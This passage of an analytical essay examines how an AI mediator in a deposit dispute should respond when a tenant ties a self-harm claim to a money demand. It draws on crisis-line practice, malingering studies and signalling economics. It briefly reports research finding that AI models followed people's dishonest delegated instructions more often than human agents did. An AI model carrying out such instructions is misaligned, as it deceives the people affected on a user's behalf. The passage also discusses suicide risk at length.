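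Critics also argue that counsellors cannot identify the people who need rescuing. Mad in America cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which experts predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, with no improvement in 50 years of research. The prospect of a police visit may also keep people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. If such fears lead people to hide suicidal thoughts or avoid the line altogether, the rule will cause some of the misses it is meant to prevent. A calculation for a single call omits the harm to people who never call.

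988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* defends intervention on the grounds that people usually remain ambivalent about suicide until the end, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service seems to be ambivalent. Acute distress can also narrow a person's thinking until they see no other way out, and psychosis, drugs or alcohol may impair their judgment further. The Lifeline accepts that police visits can be traumatic or even deadly, that hospital bills can add to the money troubles behind some crises, and that a bad experience can deter people from seeking help again. It still holds that saving a life can justify the risk. Bart Andrews, a member of one of the Lifeline's committees, told Mad in America that the choice is between a person being dead and a person being angry.

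This argument from unequal costs is strongest when an attempt is in progress. Drapeau told CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* that a person already injured in an attempt needs a response, and it is hard to disagree. For people who have not acted, the argument depends on whether involuntary help prevents deaths. Mad in America reports that the federal agency that funds 988 told Congress in April 2024 that no research had validated the emergency intervention policy. Andrews, who supports such call-outs, acknowledged that there was no evidence that hospitalising people at risk of suicide is particularly helpful. Because ambivalent callers may change their minds, there is good reason to keep them talking, but less reason to send the police when the counsellor can't tell whether that will make them safer.

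Some services try to avoid the sense of betrayal by explaining beforehand when they will call for help. Nightline Association offers its members three versions of the policy. Under the strictest, volunteers call for help only if the caller explicitly agrees. Under the loosest, giving an exact location counts as agreement, and volunteers explain this before asking for the location. The third works like the loosest, but the caller must also have become incoherent or unconscious. Under all three, volunteers offer help again every 15 to 20 minutes because a caller who refused earlier may change their mind. Most of the established helplines that Momtazian and McCarthy consulted would send an ambulance without consent only if the caller had taken steps to end their life, could no longer talk coherently and had given a location.

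### Where a mediator differs from a crisis line

Much of this practice would suit an AI mediator, which can also ask about danger and offer help without first deciding whether the tenant is honest. It has less reason than a crisis line to end the conversation early, because talking to the tenant doesn't keep another caller waiting.

Other parts of the practice depend on what a crisis line is for. The Lifeline has its counsellors ask everyone about suicide because everyone has contacted a suicide prevention service. Momtazian and McCarthy doubt that asking on every call would suit even a general listening service, and it would be stranger still for a mediator to ask at the start of a dispute over a carpet. The tenant, however, has raised the subject, so a direct question is natural. The case for involuntary help is also weaker here, because the tenant asked for help with a deposit, while a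 person who rings 988 can be said to have asked to be kept safe. A mediator that could call the police would also need what 988 centres have for that purpose, including a supervisor to consult, links with local emergency services and a review of every call-out.

The largest difference is in what a person can gain by lying. A bored or lonely person might lie to a crisis line to get attention and help, but the line has no money to award, which is a large part of why it can be so open. The mediator has influence over 2,000 dollars. Crisis lines find that most frequent callers are in real need, but hardly any callers had a financial reason to lie, so this finding is poor evidence about whether few or many tenants would bluff.

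A counsellor's duty is also mostly to one person. If a caller describes a cruel landlord, the counsellor can sympathise without hearing the landlord's side, because nothing the counsellor says will harm the landlord. A mediator that did the same and then changed its proposal in the tenant's favour would leave the landlord worse off because of a claim the landlord cannot check and might not even have seen.

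Some crisis line calls are closer to this case. In swatting, where a false report can injure a third person, the Lifeline wants counsellors to examine the story more closely before they act. When callers seem to want sexual gratification, counsellors start by treating the contact as appropriate, but they refuse any request for a counsellor of a particular gender. These callers can still talk about a real crisis, and counsellors still ask them the questions about safety. The Lifeline does not treat openness to a caller as a reason to grant whatever else the caller asks for in either case, and its practice offers no precedent for raising the tenant's 1,200 dollars.

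## Whether strategic claims and real danger exclude each other

Whether the tenant is in distress, whether they want something by saying so, and whether they are at risk are separate questions. People who call the tenant's message manipulative usually imply an answer to all three, which is that the tenant is not really in distress, wants the money and is in no danger. A tenant might be calm while writing the message, which would make the claim of distress false, and still be at risk because they tend to self-harm when an argument goes badly.

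*From behind the couch*, a column on psychiatric practice, notes that staff seldom call patients with psychosis or severe depression manipulative. They use the word for people who seem able to control their behaviour and seem to be getting something by underhand means, often when the service is short of resources. Staff cannot judge from any of this whether the patient is in danger.

The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 defines malingering as deliberately producing false or grossly exaggerated symptoms for an external incentive, such as shelter, drugs or money. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes pure malingering, in which a person invents symptoms, from partial malingering, in which they exaggerate real ones. A partial malingerer's claim of distress is strategic and may also be true.

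Contingent suicidality is a threat of suicide tied to a demand, usually for a hospital bed. *A Date With Death* (Gutheil and Schetky, 1998) gives the typical form as "Admit me to this hospital or I will kill myself". The threat shows what the person wants, but not whether they mean it. The tenant's message has the same form, though it need not be a bargaining move. Someone who has lain awake for a month over the rent may be accurately predicting what another loss would do to them.

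### How often psychiatrists suspect feigning

In *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department*, Rumschik and Appel (2018) had psychiatrists complete a questionnaire after assessing each of 405 emergency patients over one month. The psychiatrists suspected malingering to some degree in a third of the patients, and strongly or definitely suspected it in 20% (about 81 people). They thought 58% of that group were feigning suicidal thoughts, or about one in nine of all the patients they saw. The most common aim they identified was getting a hospital bed (54%).

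The psychiatrists admitted only 4% of the patients they strongly suspected of feigning. But among all the suspected patients, they were more likely to admit those they thought were feigning suicidal thoughts than those they thought were feigning something else. Even sceptical doctors seem to find claims of suicidal thoughts hard to dismiss.

These figures measure suspicion, and nobody checked whether the suspicions were correct. In three Danish emergency departments, doctors and medical students strongly suspected only 8% of 362 patients of inventing symptoms. The Danish patients may have had less to gain, or the doctors may have been less suspicious. The Danish survey also counted exaggeration separately, and staff returned questionnaires for only 44% of visits.

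Zwick and colleagues cite research in which 10% to 12% of adults admitted to hospital for suicidality later said they had malingered. In one such study, a psychiatrist and a psychologist could identify all the patients who had feigned or exaggerated, but were no better than chance at recognising those who had not. A mistaken suspicion of feigning can also last for decades. Psychiatrists once examined 12 patients whom clinicians believed to be feigning psychosis, and judged that three had schizophrenia and the rest had personality disorders or problems. Twenty years later, researchers traced ten of the 12, and all ten met the criteria for a psychotic disorder, though this was a tiny group with a different complaint.

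### What happened to the patients afterwards

If strategic claims and real danger excluded each other, people diagnosed with malingering would rarely come to harm. A study published in 2021 tested this with 4,710 visits to a psychiatric emergency service over 27 months. Clinicians diagnosed malingering in 236 of them. None of those 236 patients died by suicide within a year, while 16 of the others did.

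The group with a malingering diagnosis was too small for its zero deaths to be strong evidence of low risk. The comparison group had 16 deaths among 4,474 patients, a rate of 0.36%. At that rate, one would expect about 0.84 deaths among the 236 patients in the malingering group, and a group of that size would have none about 43% of the time. The result is compatible with a true risk anywhere from zero to about 1.3%, more than three times the comparison group's rate.

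The self-harm figures are more informative because self-harm is much more common than suicide. The researchers had self-harm data for 2,689 visits, 129 of them with a malingering diagnosis. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, those with the diagnosis had 2.52 times the odds of returning to an emergency department for self-harm within a year (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 4.70). Some of those who returned may have harmed themselves partly to get a bed, but they had still hurt themselves, and a service that ignored them after the diagnosis would have missed it.

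The best evidence on the other side is Lambert's *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality* (2002), a study of 137 patients seen for acute suicidality at a US veterans' hospital in 1993 and 1994. Lambert classified 45 as contingently suicidal because they had made a threat that depended on whether they were admitted, or had later acknowledged exaggerating to get in. Over about seven years, none of the 45 died by suicide. Among the other 92, there were seven confirmed suicides and three highly suspected ones.

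Chance is a less convincing explanation here. If both groups had the same risk, all ten deaths would fall among the 92 only about 1.6% of the time. For the seven confirmed suicides alone, the probability is 5.7%. But 45 people are too few to establish that the risk was low. Even with no deaths among them, the true risk over seven years could be as high as about 6%, well above the 1.7% over nine years that McHugh and colleagues found among people who had expressed suicidal thoughts. Four of the 45 also made at least one suicide attempt serious enough to put them in hospital, compared with 17 of the 92.

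The comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Lambert acknowledges. About 95% of the patients were men, and most were middle-aged. Patients in the contingent group were more often homeless, dependent on drugs or alcohol, or in legal trouble, while the others more often had major depression, so the difference in deaths may have had little to do with the demand for a bed. Lambert also relied largely on the hospital's own records to find deaths and attempts. Homeless patients are easy to lose track of, which could have made the contingent group look safer than it was.

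The difference also took years to appear. *Characteristics and six-month outcome of patients who use suicide threats* (Lambert and Bonner, 1996) had followed the same patients for six months and found few suicide attempts in either group. Lambert reports no significant difference between the groups at that point. The study therefore offers almost no help to a mediator who needs to know whether the tenant is safe tonight.

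Suppose, though, that Lambert's contrast is real. About 9% of the contingent patients and 18% of the others survived at least one serious attempt, so one might guess that tying a claim to a demand halves the harm a response can avert. B would then fall from 1,000 to 500 in the earlier illustrative table of three responses. The threshold probability for sending a supportive message with a crisis number would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would not change the decision. The threshold for an emergency call-out would rise from 17% to 200/650, or about 31%, which could change it. Evidence that the tenant wants the money may therefore be a reason to hesitate before sending an ambulance, but it is not a reason to withhold the crisis number.

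### People who want something and mean it

Dear, Thomson and Hills (2000) examined in *Self-Harm in Prison* whether self-harm can be both strategic and dangerous. They interviewed 74 prisoners within three days of an act of self-harm, asked about the main motive, and measured suicidal intent on a standard scale. Medical staff assessed how far each act had endangered the prisoner's life.

Of the 18 prisoners who gave manipulative motives, only six showed low suicidal intent, whereas nearly all should have if wanting something ruled out wanting to die. Three had put their lives at moderate risk or worse. With so few people, the share whose intent was more than low could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 87%, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero. The prisoners reported their motives themselves, so the result does not depend on staff having guessed them correctly.

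The interviews show that a person can be trying to influence others and be suicidal at the same time. But the two-thirds figure can't be applied to everyone who makes strategic claims. Everyone in the study had already harmed themselves, while the tenant has only written a message, and prison is much harsher than an online dispute.

*Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder* (Berlot, Pollak and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger group of patients. People with this disorder have real symptoms, such as seizures or weakness, that doctors sometimes mistake for pretence. Among 2,607 patients whose records also listed malingering, 45% had a record of suicidal thoughts and 12% had a record of a suicide attempt, compared with 12% and 2% of the 142,773 patients with no record of feigning. Some of the suicidal thoughts may have been part of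 what doctors believed the patients were feigning. The patients listed as malingering also had more mental illness, addiction and poverty, so the label itself need not explain the difference. But their rate of recorded suicide attempts was still roughly seven times that of the other patients, so the label gave doctors no reason to worry less about them.

### What clinicians know that a mediator does not

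In these studies, people who had examined the patients gave them the label. Zwick and colleagues describe a 50-year-old man who told a triage nurse he was not suicidal, then came back while waiting for a room and said he was. The emergency doctor wanted to admit him. The psychiatric team checked his records at several hospitals and found that he visited emergency departments almost daily. He had recently told another hospital he was taking three prescribed drugs, but a prescription database showed no outpatient prescriptions for them. During a long interview, he became hostile and claimed symptoms of alcohol withdrawal that nobody could observe. The team strongly suspected malingering and discharged him.

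The mediator has less evidence than even the emergency doctor, who had at least seen the patient. If the mediator picked out 236 strategic claims from text alone, its list would probably include many more people in real danger than the psychiatrists' list did. The studies of outcomes therefore cannot justify an AI system in being less careful with people it suspects of making strategic claims.

### What the label does to care

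*A systematic review and mixed-methods synthesis of the experiences, perceptions and attitudes* (Hewson, Gutridge and colleagues, 2022) combined 32 studies of how prison staff see self-harm. Most of the studies were from the UK, and together they had 6,389 participants. Staff most often explained self-harm as an attempt to manipulate others. Many divided self-harm into genuine and non-genuine, and saw prisoners in the second group as less deserving of help. Some resisted opening the formal safety procedure that prisons in England and Wales use for people at risk, and some thought that manipulative self-harm called for isolation or less attention.

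Hewson and colleagues rated only seven of the 32 studies as good. All of them collected data at a single point in time, so they cannot establish that the label causes worse care, and staff who are already hostile may be quicker to use it. However, some staff told interviewers that they held back from prisoners they saw this way. If Dear and colleagues are right that manipulative motives often go with suicidal intent, those staff were withholding care from some of the prisoners most likely to need it.

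Hospital staff can show disbelief in subtler ways. Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues (2023), in *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*, analysed five videos of assessments at an English emergency department. In three of them, the practitioner repeatedly replaced the patient's account with a different one, for instance by pointing out that the patient had earlier claimed to be coping. One practitioner asked what the patient had expected when they rang the 111 health line, as though someone who asks for help cannot intend to die. The 988 Lifeline treats asking for help as a sign of ambivalence, and an ambivalent person can still be in danger.

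Patients said this treatment left them more distressed, less hopeful and less willing to seek help in another crisis. The three assessments show that a practitioner can communicate disbelief without accusing anyone of lying. Bergen and colleagues chose them from a set of 46 as especially clear examples, so they can't be used to judge how common the practice is. A mediator that asked the tenant why they had seemed fine an hour ago would be doing the same thing.

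Disbelief can also push people to prove that they meant it. *Mental health practitioners' experiences and practices in making decisions about onward care* (Suzuki, Bakou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of emergency department staff, some of whom said that patients felt compelled to escalate their self-harm before services would respond. This evidence is based on staff impressions, but a mediator that tells the tenant it doubts them does give them a reason to prove it wrong.

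### Whether the demand should count

Many clinicians nevertheless think it is a mistake to ignore what the patient is asking for. Undark's *The Malingering Pandemic* (2019), an essay by a psychiatrist with ten years' experience in New York emergency rooms, describes a man who eventually admitted that he had never been mentally ill. Each month, when his disability payments ran out, he got free food and a bed on a psychiatric ward because doctors were afraid to turn him away. Zwick and colleagues note that someone else may need that bed. They also cite a study in which almost half of the patients suspected of malingering wanted food or shelter, which a hospital stay provides only briefly and at great expense.

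Admission can harm the patient as well. *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain* (Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai, 2026) warns that people who feign illness may receive antipsychotic drugs they do not need, with serious effects on the heart and metabolism. Admission may do little good even for patients who are ill. *Discharging your patients who display contingency-based suicidality* (Bundy, Schreiber and Pascualy, 2014) says that such patients typically do not respond to hospital care, and often have a poorly treated illness and many unmet social needs. It advises doctors who discharge them to document a follow-up plan and contact the people who will support them. Lambert similarly wanted to keep hospital beds for patients whose suicidality was less contingent, while still offering the others more suitable services.

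The usual reply is that a threat made for gain can still end in a death. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes agreements that let patients consent in advance to compulsory care, but concedes that a patient who leaves without a bed may die from self-harm that they did not mean to be fatal. Doctors also cannot safely set this worry aside by predicting who will die. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice* that traditional measures for predicting suicide have repeatedly proved ineffective, and they want clinicians to concentrate on helping each patient instead.

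Another objection is that suspicion falls more heavily on some patients than others. Cardiff University's *Suicidal ideation or malingering* argues that even the phrase "threatening suicide" casts the patient as a blackmailer. It treats this as testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. Berlot and colleagues found patterns consistent with this objection. Black patients made up 25% of those with a malingering record and 15% of those with no record of feigning. Housing or money problems were documented for 39% of the first group and 6% of the second. Medical records cannot show how much of this pattern reflects prejudice and how much reflects motive, because a person with nowhere to sleep has more to gain from a bed.

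People with more to gain from a bluff also have more reason to despair, which is the main problem with treating a motive as evidence against a claim. A tenant who cannot pay the rent without the deposit would gain the most from a successful bluff and would also be hurt the most by losing the deposit. A mediator that became more sceptical as the money mattered more would be most sceptical of the people with the best reasons to be in distress.

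Psychiatrists cannot easily avoid the problem, because the patient is demanding a hospital bed, which is also what the hospital would use to keep them safe. A doctor who refuses the bed withholds protection from any patient who meant the threat. The tenant, however, is asking for money, which would not be part of keeping them safe, so the mediator has much less need than a psychiatrist to find out whether the tenant is bluffing.

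## How rewarding distress claims changes who makes them

If a mediator gives better terms to tenants who say they are in distress, more tenants will probably say so, and a smaller share of the claims will be true. The probability p in the threshold formula therefore depends partly on what tenants gain by claiming distress. Bundling means that one distress claim triggers both a protective response and a better substantive decision, for instance a crisis number and another 500 dollars of the deposit. Under bundling, a calm tenant has a reason to write the same message as a desperate one.

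### When talk is cheap

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to explain why people can sometimes believe such messages anyway. A company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would enjoy the demanding job with high ability but be miserable in it with low ability, the company can ask her which she has, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

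A conversation about safety is valuable to a tenant in danger and mostly a nuisance to one who is bluffing, so a claim that wins only a conversation is fairly believable. Every tenant wants money, so a claim that wins money is harder to believe, as with the well-paid job. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general result that if the sender always wants the same one of two responses, the message carries no information in any equilibrium, where each side is responding as well as it can to the other.

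Most conflicts of interest are milder than that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that people who want to exaggerate only somewhat can still convey some information, though only in vague terms, and that they can convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's.

Suppose distress runs from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and everyone wants the mediator to think them 0.1 worse than they are. Exact reports cannot last, because everyone would add 0.1. Two vague messages can last if people below 0.3 say "mild" and people above it say "severe". The mediator then uses each group's average as an estimate, 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "severe". Someone at exactly 0.3 wants the mediator to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so they gain nothing by switching. People below 0.3 do better with "mild" and people above it with "severe".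 If everyone wanted to exaggerate by b, the dividing line would be at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero and everyone says "severe", so the mediator learns nothing from the report.

### A thousand disputants

Most people dislike making a false distress claim. In an illustrative model with invented numbers, 1,000 people are in disputes, and 20 of them are in distress and say so. The other 980 are not in distress, and each would lie only for some minimum amount of money. These minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 dollars, so one person would make a false claim for 50 dollars and another would refuse 1,900.

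While a claim wins only support, none of the 980 has a reason to make one. The mediator receives 20 claims, all of them true, and p is 100%. Then the mediator starts giving a concession worth 500 dollars to anyone who claims distress. Everyone with a price below 500 dollars now makes a claim. That is a quarter of the 980, or 245 people, so

p = 20 / (20 + 245) ≈ 7.5%.

The people on the other side of these disputes are the most obvious losers. Together they give up $132,500, of which $122,500 goes to people who are not in distress.

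Bundling can also harm the 20 people in distress. On the earlier illustrative figures, an emergency call-out does more good than harm only if the claim is at least 17% likely to be true, and bundling has pushed every claim below that threshold. Calling for all 265 claimants would do 19,000 units of good in the true cases and 49,000 units of harm in the false ones, so a mediator that weighs good against harm will call for nobody, including the 20 people it would have called for before. The supportive message is still worth sending, because its threshold is 0.1% and p would be 2% even if all 980 other people lied.

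Asking more questions helps less once the concession exists. A tenant who wants 500 dollars has a reason to give alarming answers too, although some would back down when the conversation turned to ambulances. The mediator's developer also can't find the problem in records from before the concession. Every claim in them would be true, and the developer might see that as a good reason to introduce the concession.

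In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) analyses a richer model in which bigger lies carry bigger penalties. As the penalties shrink, people exaggerate more and their claims convey less. Listeners expect exaggeration and allow for it, so they are not systematically fooled. But they make the same allowance for someone who speaks plainly, and so underestimate what that person describes. A mediator who had learned to expect dramatic words, for example, would underestimate the despair of a tenant who used modest ones.

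### How much lying it takes

The 7.5% depends on the invented numbers, and other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | True claims | False claims | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 500-dollar concession | 20 | 245 | 7.5% |
| Concession of 100 dollars | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Concession of 800 dollars | 20 | 392 | 4.9% |
| 100 people in distress | 100 | 225 | 31% |
| 5 people in distress | 5 | 249 | 2% |
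| Only 1% of the others would lie | 20 | 10 | 67% |

With a threshold of 17%, the call-out stops being worthwhile when false claims outnumber true ones by more than 4.75 to 1. In the original model, that means 95 false claims, or about one in ten of the people who are not in distress. A concession of $194 is enough to produce that many. The threshold was uncertain, and the limit would be 380 false claims at 5% and 38 at 34%.

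If almost nobody lies, as in the last row, bundling does not damage the protective response. Anyone who thinks people rarely fake despair can therefore reasonably reject the argument that bundling endangers those who are telling the truth. But about 30 people would still lose 500 dollars each because their opponent claimed to be in distress, and about 20 of those claims would be true.

The model also assumes that everyone in distress speaks up without a reward, but many people conceal suicidal thoughts. Suppose ten of the 20 would say nothing without a financial reward. Bundling would then get a crisis number to ten more people, which is a real benefit, but it would also bring in 245 false claims. Other ways to encourage people to speak would attract fewer false claims. For example, the mediator could tell the tenant exactly what will happen if they say yes, since fear of the consequences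 is one reason people hide such thoughts.

### How readily people lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. Participants typically saw the result of a die roll or coin toss in private, reported it, and received more money for some reports than for others. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could compare a group's reports with the results expected by chance. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If everyone either told the truth or lied for the maximum payment, about a quarter were lying, coincidentally the same share as in the model.

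Some of the findings count against the model, in which false claims rise steadily with the reward. Raising the payments as much as 500-fold made little difference. If the experiments are the better guide, cutting the concession from 500 dollars to 100 might not reduce the number of liars much. Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. When they raised the chance of an honest high-paying result from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim it rose by almost 30 percentage points. They concluded that people want to be honest and also to look honest, and a lucky report looks less suspicious when luck is common. Distress is probably rare in deposit disputes, so a false claim would stand out, which should deter some people. Misreporting a coin toss is also a much smaller lie than falsely telling a stranger that you might harm yourself, so a quarter may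 well be too high.

But people seem to lie more readily to machines. In two experiments with 848 people, reported in *Honesty in the digital age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche found that participants cheated for money about three times more when dealing with a machine than with a person. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information quotes Cohn's more cautious "more than twice as likely". In the second experiment, dishonest people preferred the machine when they had a chance to cheat, so an AI mediator might attract more than its share of them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or on-screen character that showed it was aware of the situation, even if it could not intervene. A mediator that refers to details of the lease might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested that on distress claims.

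A tenant may be able to leave the lie to an AI agent. *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports on research in *Nature* in which people behaved less honestly when they could hand a task to an AI system. Neuroscience News adds that honesty fell to between 12% and 16% when they only had to set the system a broad goal, and that AI models followed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. A tenant who would never type a false threat of self-harm might still tell an AI agent to get back as much of the deposit as it can, without looking closely at how.

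Nobody appears to have published the rate at which people make false distress claims to AI systems. The closest research uses simulated customers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) draws on marketing research about difficult customers, including those with illegitimate complaints, to build artificial users for testing AI agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a language model plays a service agent handling complaints. Its instructions allow refunds and compensation only when the record supports them, but allow a goodwill gesture when a problem has significantly affected the customer. Since a customer can assert that effect without evidence, a company could introduce a little bundling this way without meaning to.

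Simulated customers can show how a system responds to a false claim, but not how many real people would make one. A mediation service could get a better estimate by comparing how often people claim distress when it can improve their terms and when they know it cannot. The difference would show how many extra claims people make because of the money, though some of those would be true claims that people would otherwise have kept to themselves.

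### Where claims seem to have followed rewards

Psychiatric wards offer some thin evidence. In *Two Cases of Feigned Homicidality*, Madan, Graypel and Felthous (2021) argue that sixty years ago hardly anyone would have threatened to kill somebody just to get into an American hospital, because an involuntary stay could last months or years. Stays are now short, and they offer a bed, meals, a comfortable place to come off drugs, or a way to avoid jail. The psychiatrists believe feigned threats have become more common as a result, but acknowledge that data are lacking. They also note that homelessness among the mentally ill and addiction to street drugs have grown. More people now need a bed, so any increase in feigned threats may be due as much to desperation as to shorter stays.

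One of the two cases is more persuasive than the general impression. A man came to an emergency room saying that he heard voices and felt suicidal and homicidal. He had been admitted two months earlier with similar complaints. During that stay, staff discovered that a woman on the ward was related to him and told him he would have to move to another hospital. He then said that the voices and suicidal thoughts had gone. This time he and the woman hid their connection. She later confessed that they were a homeless couple and had both feigned symptoms to get somewhere to stay for a week. They did need help with housing, but the man's claims of distress depended on whether those claims could get him a bed near his partner.

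People can exaggerate distress to get care, even when no money is involved. *Patient and family organization perspectives on poor treatment*, a study of adult psychiatry in Sweden, reports that high thresholds for care led patients to exaggerate. One participant described people who say they are suicidal when they are not, because it might get them treatment or a hospital bed. These patients may well have been in distress, but they had learned which kind of distress the service would respond to. Scarce help can therefore attract exaggerated claims, but a crisis number is not scarce, and a mediator can give it to everyone who asks.

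When a claim wins money, somebody usually has to check it, and even a well-equipped agency can do this badly. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust (2004), in *How Large are the Classification Errors*, compared the US Social Security Administration's final decisions on people who applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996 with the applicants' answers about their health in a separate survey. They estimated that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that 60% of those turned down were disabled. These estimates assume that applicants describe themselves accurately on average. If applicants tend to overstate their disability in surveys too, the 60% is too high and the 20% too low.

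More recent work also finds many wrongful rejections. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, found that women whose disabilities limited their work were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than comparable men, because assessors credited the women with more remaining capacity to work. These studies do not establish that higher benefits produce more false claims, but they suggest how hard it would be for a mediator to reward distress claims and screen out the false ones. The Social Security Administration has health indicators and several stages of appeal, and it still seems to reject many valid claims.

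### Making claims costly

When anyone can easily make a claim, the usual remedy is to make it harder for liars to make. The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to hiring. As Encyclopedia.pub explains, employers can learn something about a worker's ability from a qualification because less able workers find it harder to get. Suppose a better job is worth 100 to everyone, and the effort of getting the qualification is equivalent to losing 50 for an able worker and 150 for a less able one. Only the able worker will get the qualification.

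A signal can also work when it takes the same effort from everyone, provided that the reward is worth more to those in need. The biologist John Maynard Smith explored this in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of how chicks beg for food. The game is named after the English poet who, according to a story, was dying of a wound when he gave his water to another man whose need he said was greater. Suppose a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 2 to a well-fed one, and begging uses energy worth 3. Only the hungry chick gains by begging, so the parent can trust the signal. However, the hungry chick ends up with 7 instead of 10 because it has to beg.

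Governments do something similar when they make benefits tiresome to claim. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such burdens ordeals. If a benefit is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another, a procedure that imposes a burden of 11 units on each will deter only the second. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care. Nichols and Zeckhauser say an ordeal works well only if it burdens impostors substantially more than the people the benefit is for.

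Making an ordeal harsher does not necessarily make it better at selecting people in need. In a field experiment in Indonesia, Purnamasari, Wai-Poi and their colleagues found that requiring people to apply for aid targeted it better towards the poor. But when the researchers made applicants travel further, fewer people applied and the targeting did not improve.

Proving distress tends to be harder for people who are in distress than for people who are faking it. Filling in forms, finding a doctor's letter, waiting a week and telling a consistent story all take more effort in a crisis. Suppose the mediator in the model demands paperwork that takes effort worth 100 dollars to a calm person and 600 dollars to a distressed person. The concession is now worth only 400 dollars to a bluffer, so the number of false claims falls from 245 to 196. But if the money is worth 500 dollars to the 20 people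 in distress as well, none of them will complete the paperwork, and every claim that reaches the mediator will be false.

Some distressed tenants would value the money much more, perhaps because they would otherwise lose their home, and they might finish the paperwork despite the difficulty. But the 196 bluffers would finish it too. To deter every bluffer, the paperwork would have to take a calm person at least 500 dollars' worth of effort, and it would presumably then take a person in crisis several times as much.

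Nichols and Zeckhauser also suggest a gentler way to filter out impostors, by giving help in a form that only the intended recipients want. Their example is basic housing, which is worth less than its cash price to someone secretly well off. A long conversation with a counsellor is likewise worth little to a tenant who only wants the deposit.

Requiring anyone who takes the 500 dollars to accept an emergency visit would deter bluffers. It would also deter people in real danger who fear the police or a hospital stay, and polling on 988 suggests there are many of them.

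### When people have to prove it

Both patients and the emergency department staff in the review by Suzuki and colleagues say that people can feel they have to get worse before a service will take them seriously. *Exploring the Processes Involved in Seeking Help from a General Practitioner* describes young people at risk of suicide who felt they had to escalate their behaviour to match how they felt inside. Some had harmed themselves more seriously after a doctor played down their distress. The patient in *Believe me, only I know how I feel* had learned that she needed to prove she was ill enough, or the hospital might discharge her while she was still suicidal. Patients with eating disorders said much the same in *It All Exists Within Me*, and one said that the system motivates people to want to get worse.

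In signalling terms, an injury is a costly signal, and it is a terrible one to reward because it harms the person who sends it, and the people most likely to send it are already in danger. A mediator that told the tenant it needed more evidence before changing its offer would give them a financial reason to escalate, on top of whatever distress they already felt.

Other people respond to a demand for proof by giving up. *Stigma as a barrier to early intervention among youth* describes young people in Ontario who put off seeking help because they doubted they were "sick enough". One later needed hospital treatment that they thought earlier care could have prevented. University students who had harmed themselves feared taking the place of someone who needed help more, according to *‘Am I really the priority here?’*. Tests of severity can also fail people who hide their distress well. In *Qualitative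 investigation of relatives’ and service users’ experience of mental healthcare*, people with bipolar disorder said services did not consider them ill enough because they looked well or spoke clearly about their risk. One recalled being told that they could not be depressed because they had washed and dressed.

These are mostly small interview studies, so they cannot show how often this happens, and the reward was care rather than money. But both reactions they describe would make a mediator's evidence worse. If the mediator demanded proof, some people in danger would increase the danger and others would say nothing, while a calm bluffer could try to meet whatever standard the mediator set.

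### Why reputation does not solve the problem

Most people want others to think them honest, so the risk of a bad reputation helps discourage false claims between a landlord and tenant who live in the same small town. It is less effective on an online service, where the tenant may never deal with the same landlord or mediator again, and someone with a bad record can often open a new account.

Checking identities more strictly would not help much, because a reputation for honesty also requires someone to find out who lied. Online sellers can earn one because buyers eventually see whether they got what they ordered, but the mediator may never learn whether the tenant was in danger. If the tenant is well a week later, they may have been bluffing, or the crisis may have passed, perhaps because someone took it seriously.

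The service could instead count claims and trust people less each time they made one. But the person with the most claims might be a habitual bluffer or might have a recurring illness, and crisis lines find that many of their most frequent callers are seriously unwell. A tenant with a recurring illness might hold back a claim in case a worse night came, knowing that each claim would make the next less likely to be believed.

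## Giving support to everyone while the decision stays the same

A mediation service that cannot check distress claims, and would hurt people in danger by demanding proof, can still stop rewarding the claims with money. It should respond protectively to every distress claim. Its substantive decision should be invariant, meaning the same with and without the claim if all other facts are equal. When the tenant writes that losing the deposit would make them harm themselves, the mediator turns to their safety at once. Then it proposes that the landlord return 1,200 dollars, the same amount it was about to propose before the message arrived.

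The condition about other facts matters because people in distress also say relevant things. If the tenant writes that they cannot cope and that they have found the receipt for cleaning the carpet, the receipt may change the proposal. Invariance also protects the tenant. A mediator that suspects a bluff may not cut its proposal to 1,000 dollars, any more than a mediator that pities the tenant may raise it to 1,500. (In some disputes a person's distress is itself relevant to what they are owed, and those need separate treatment.)

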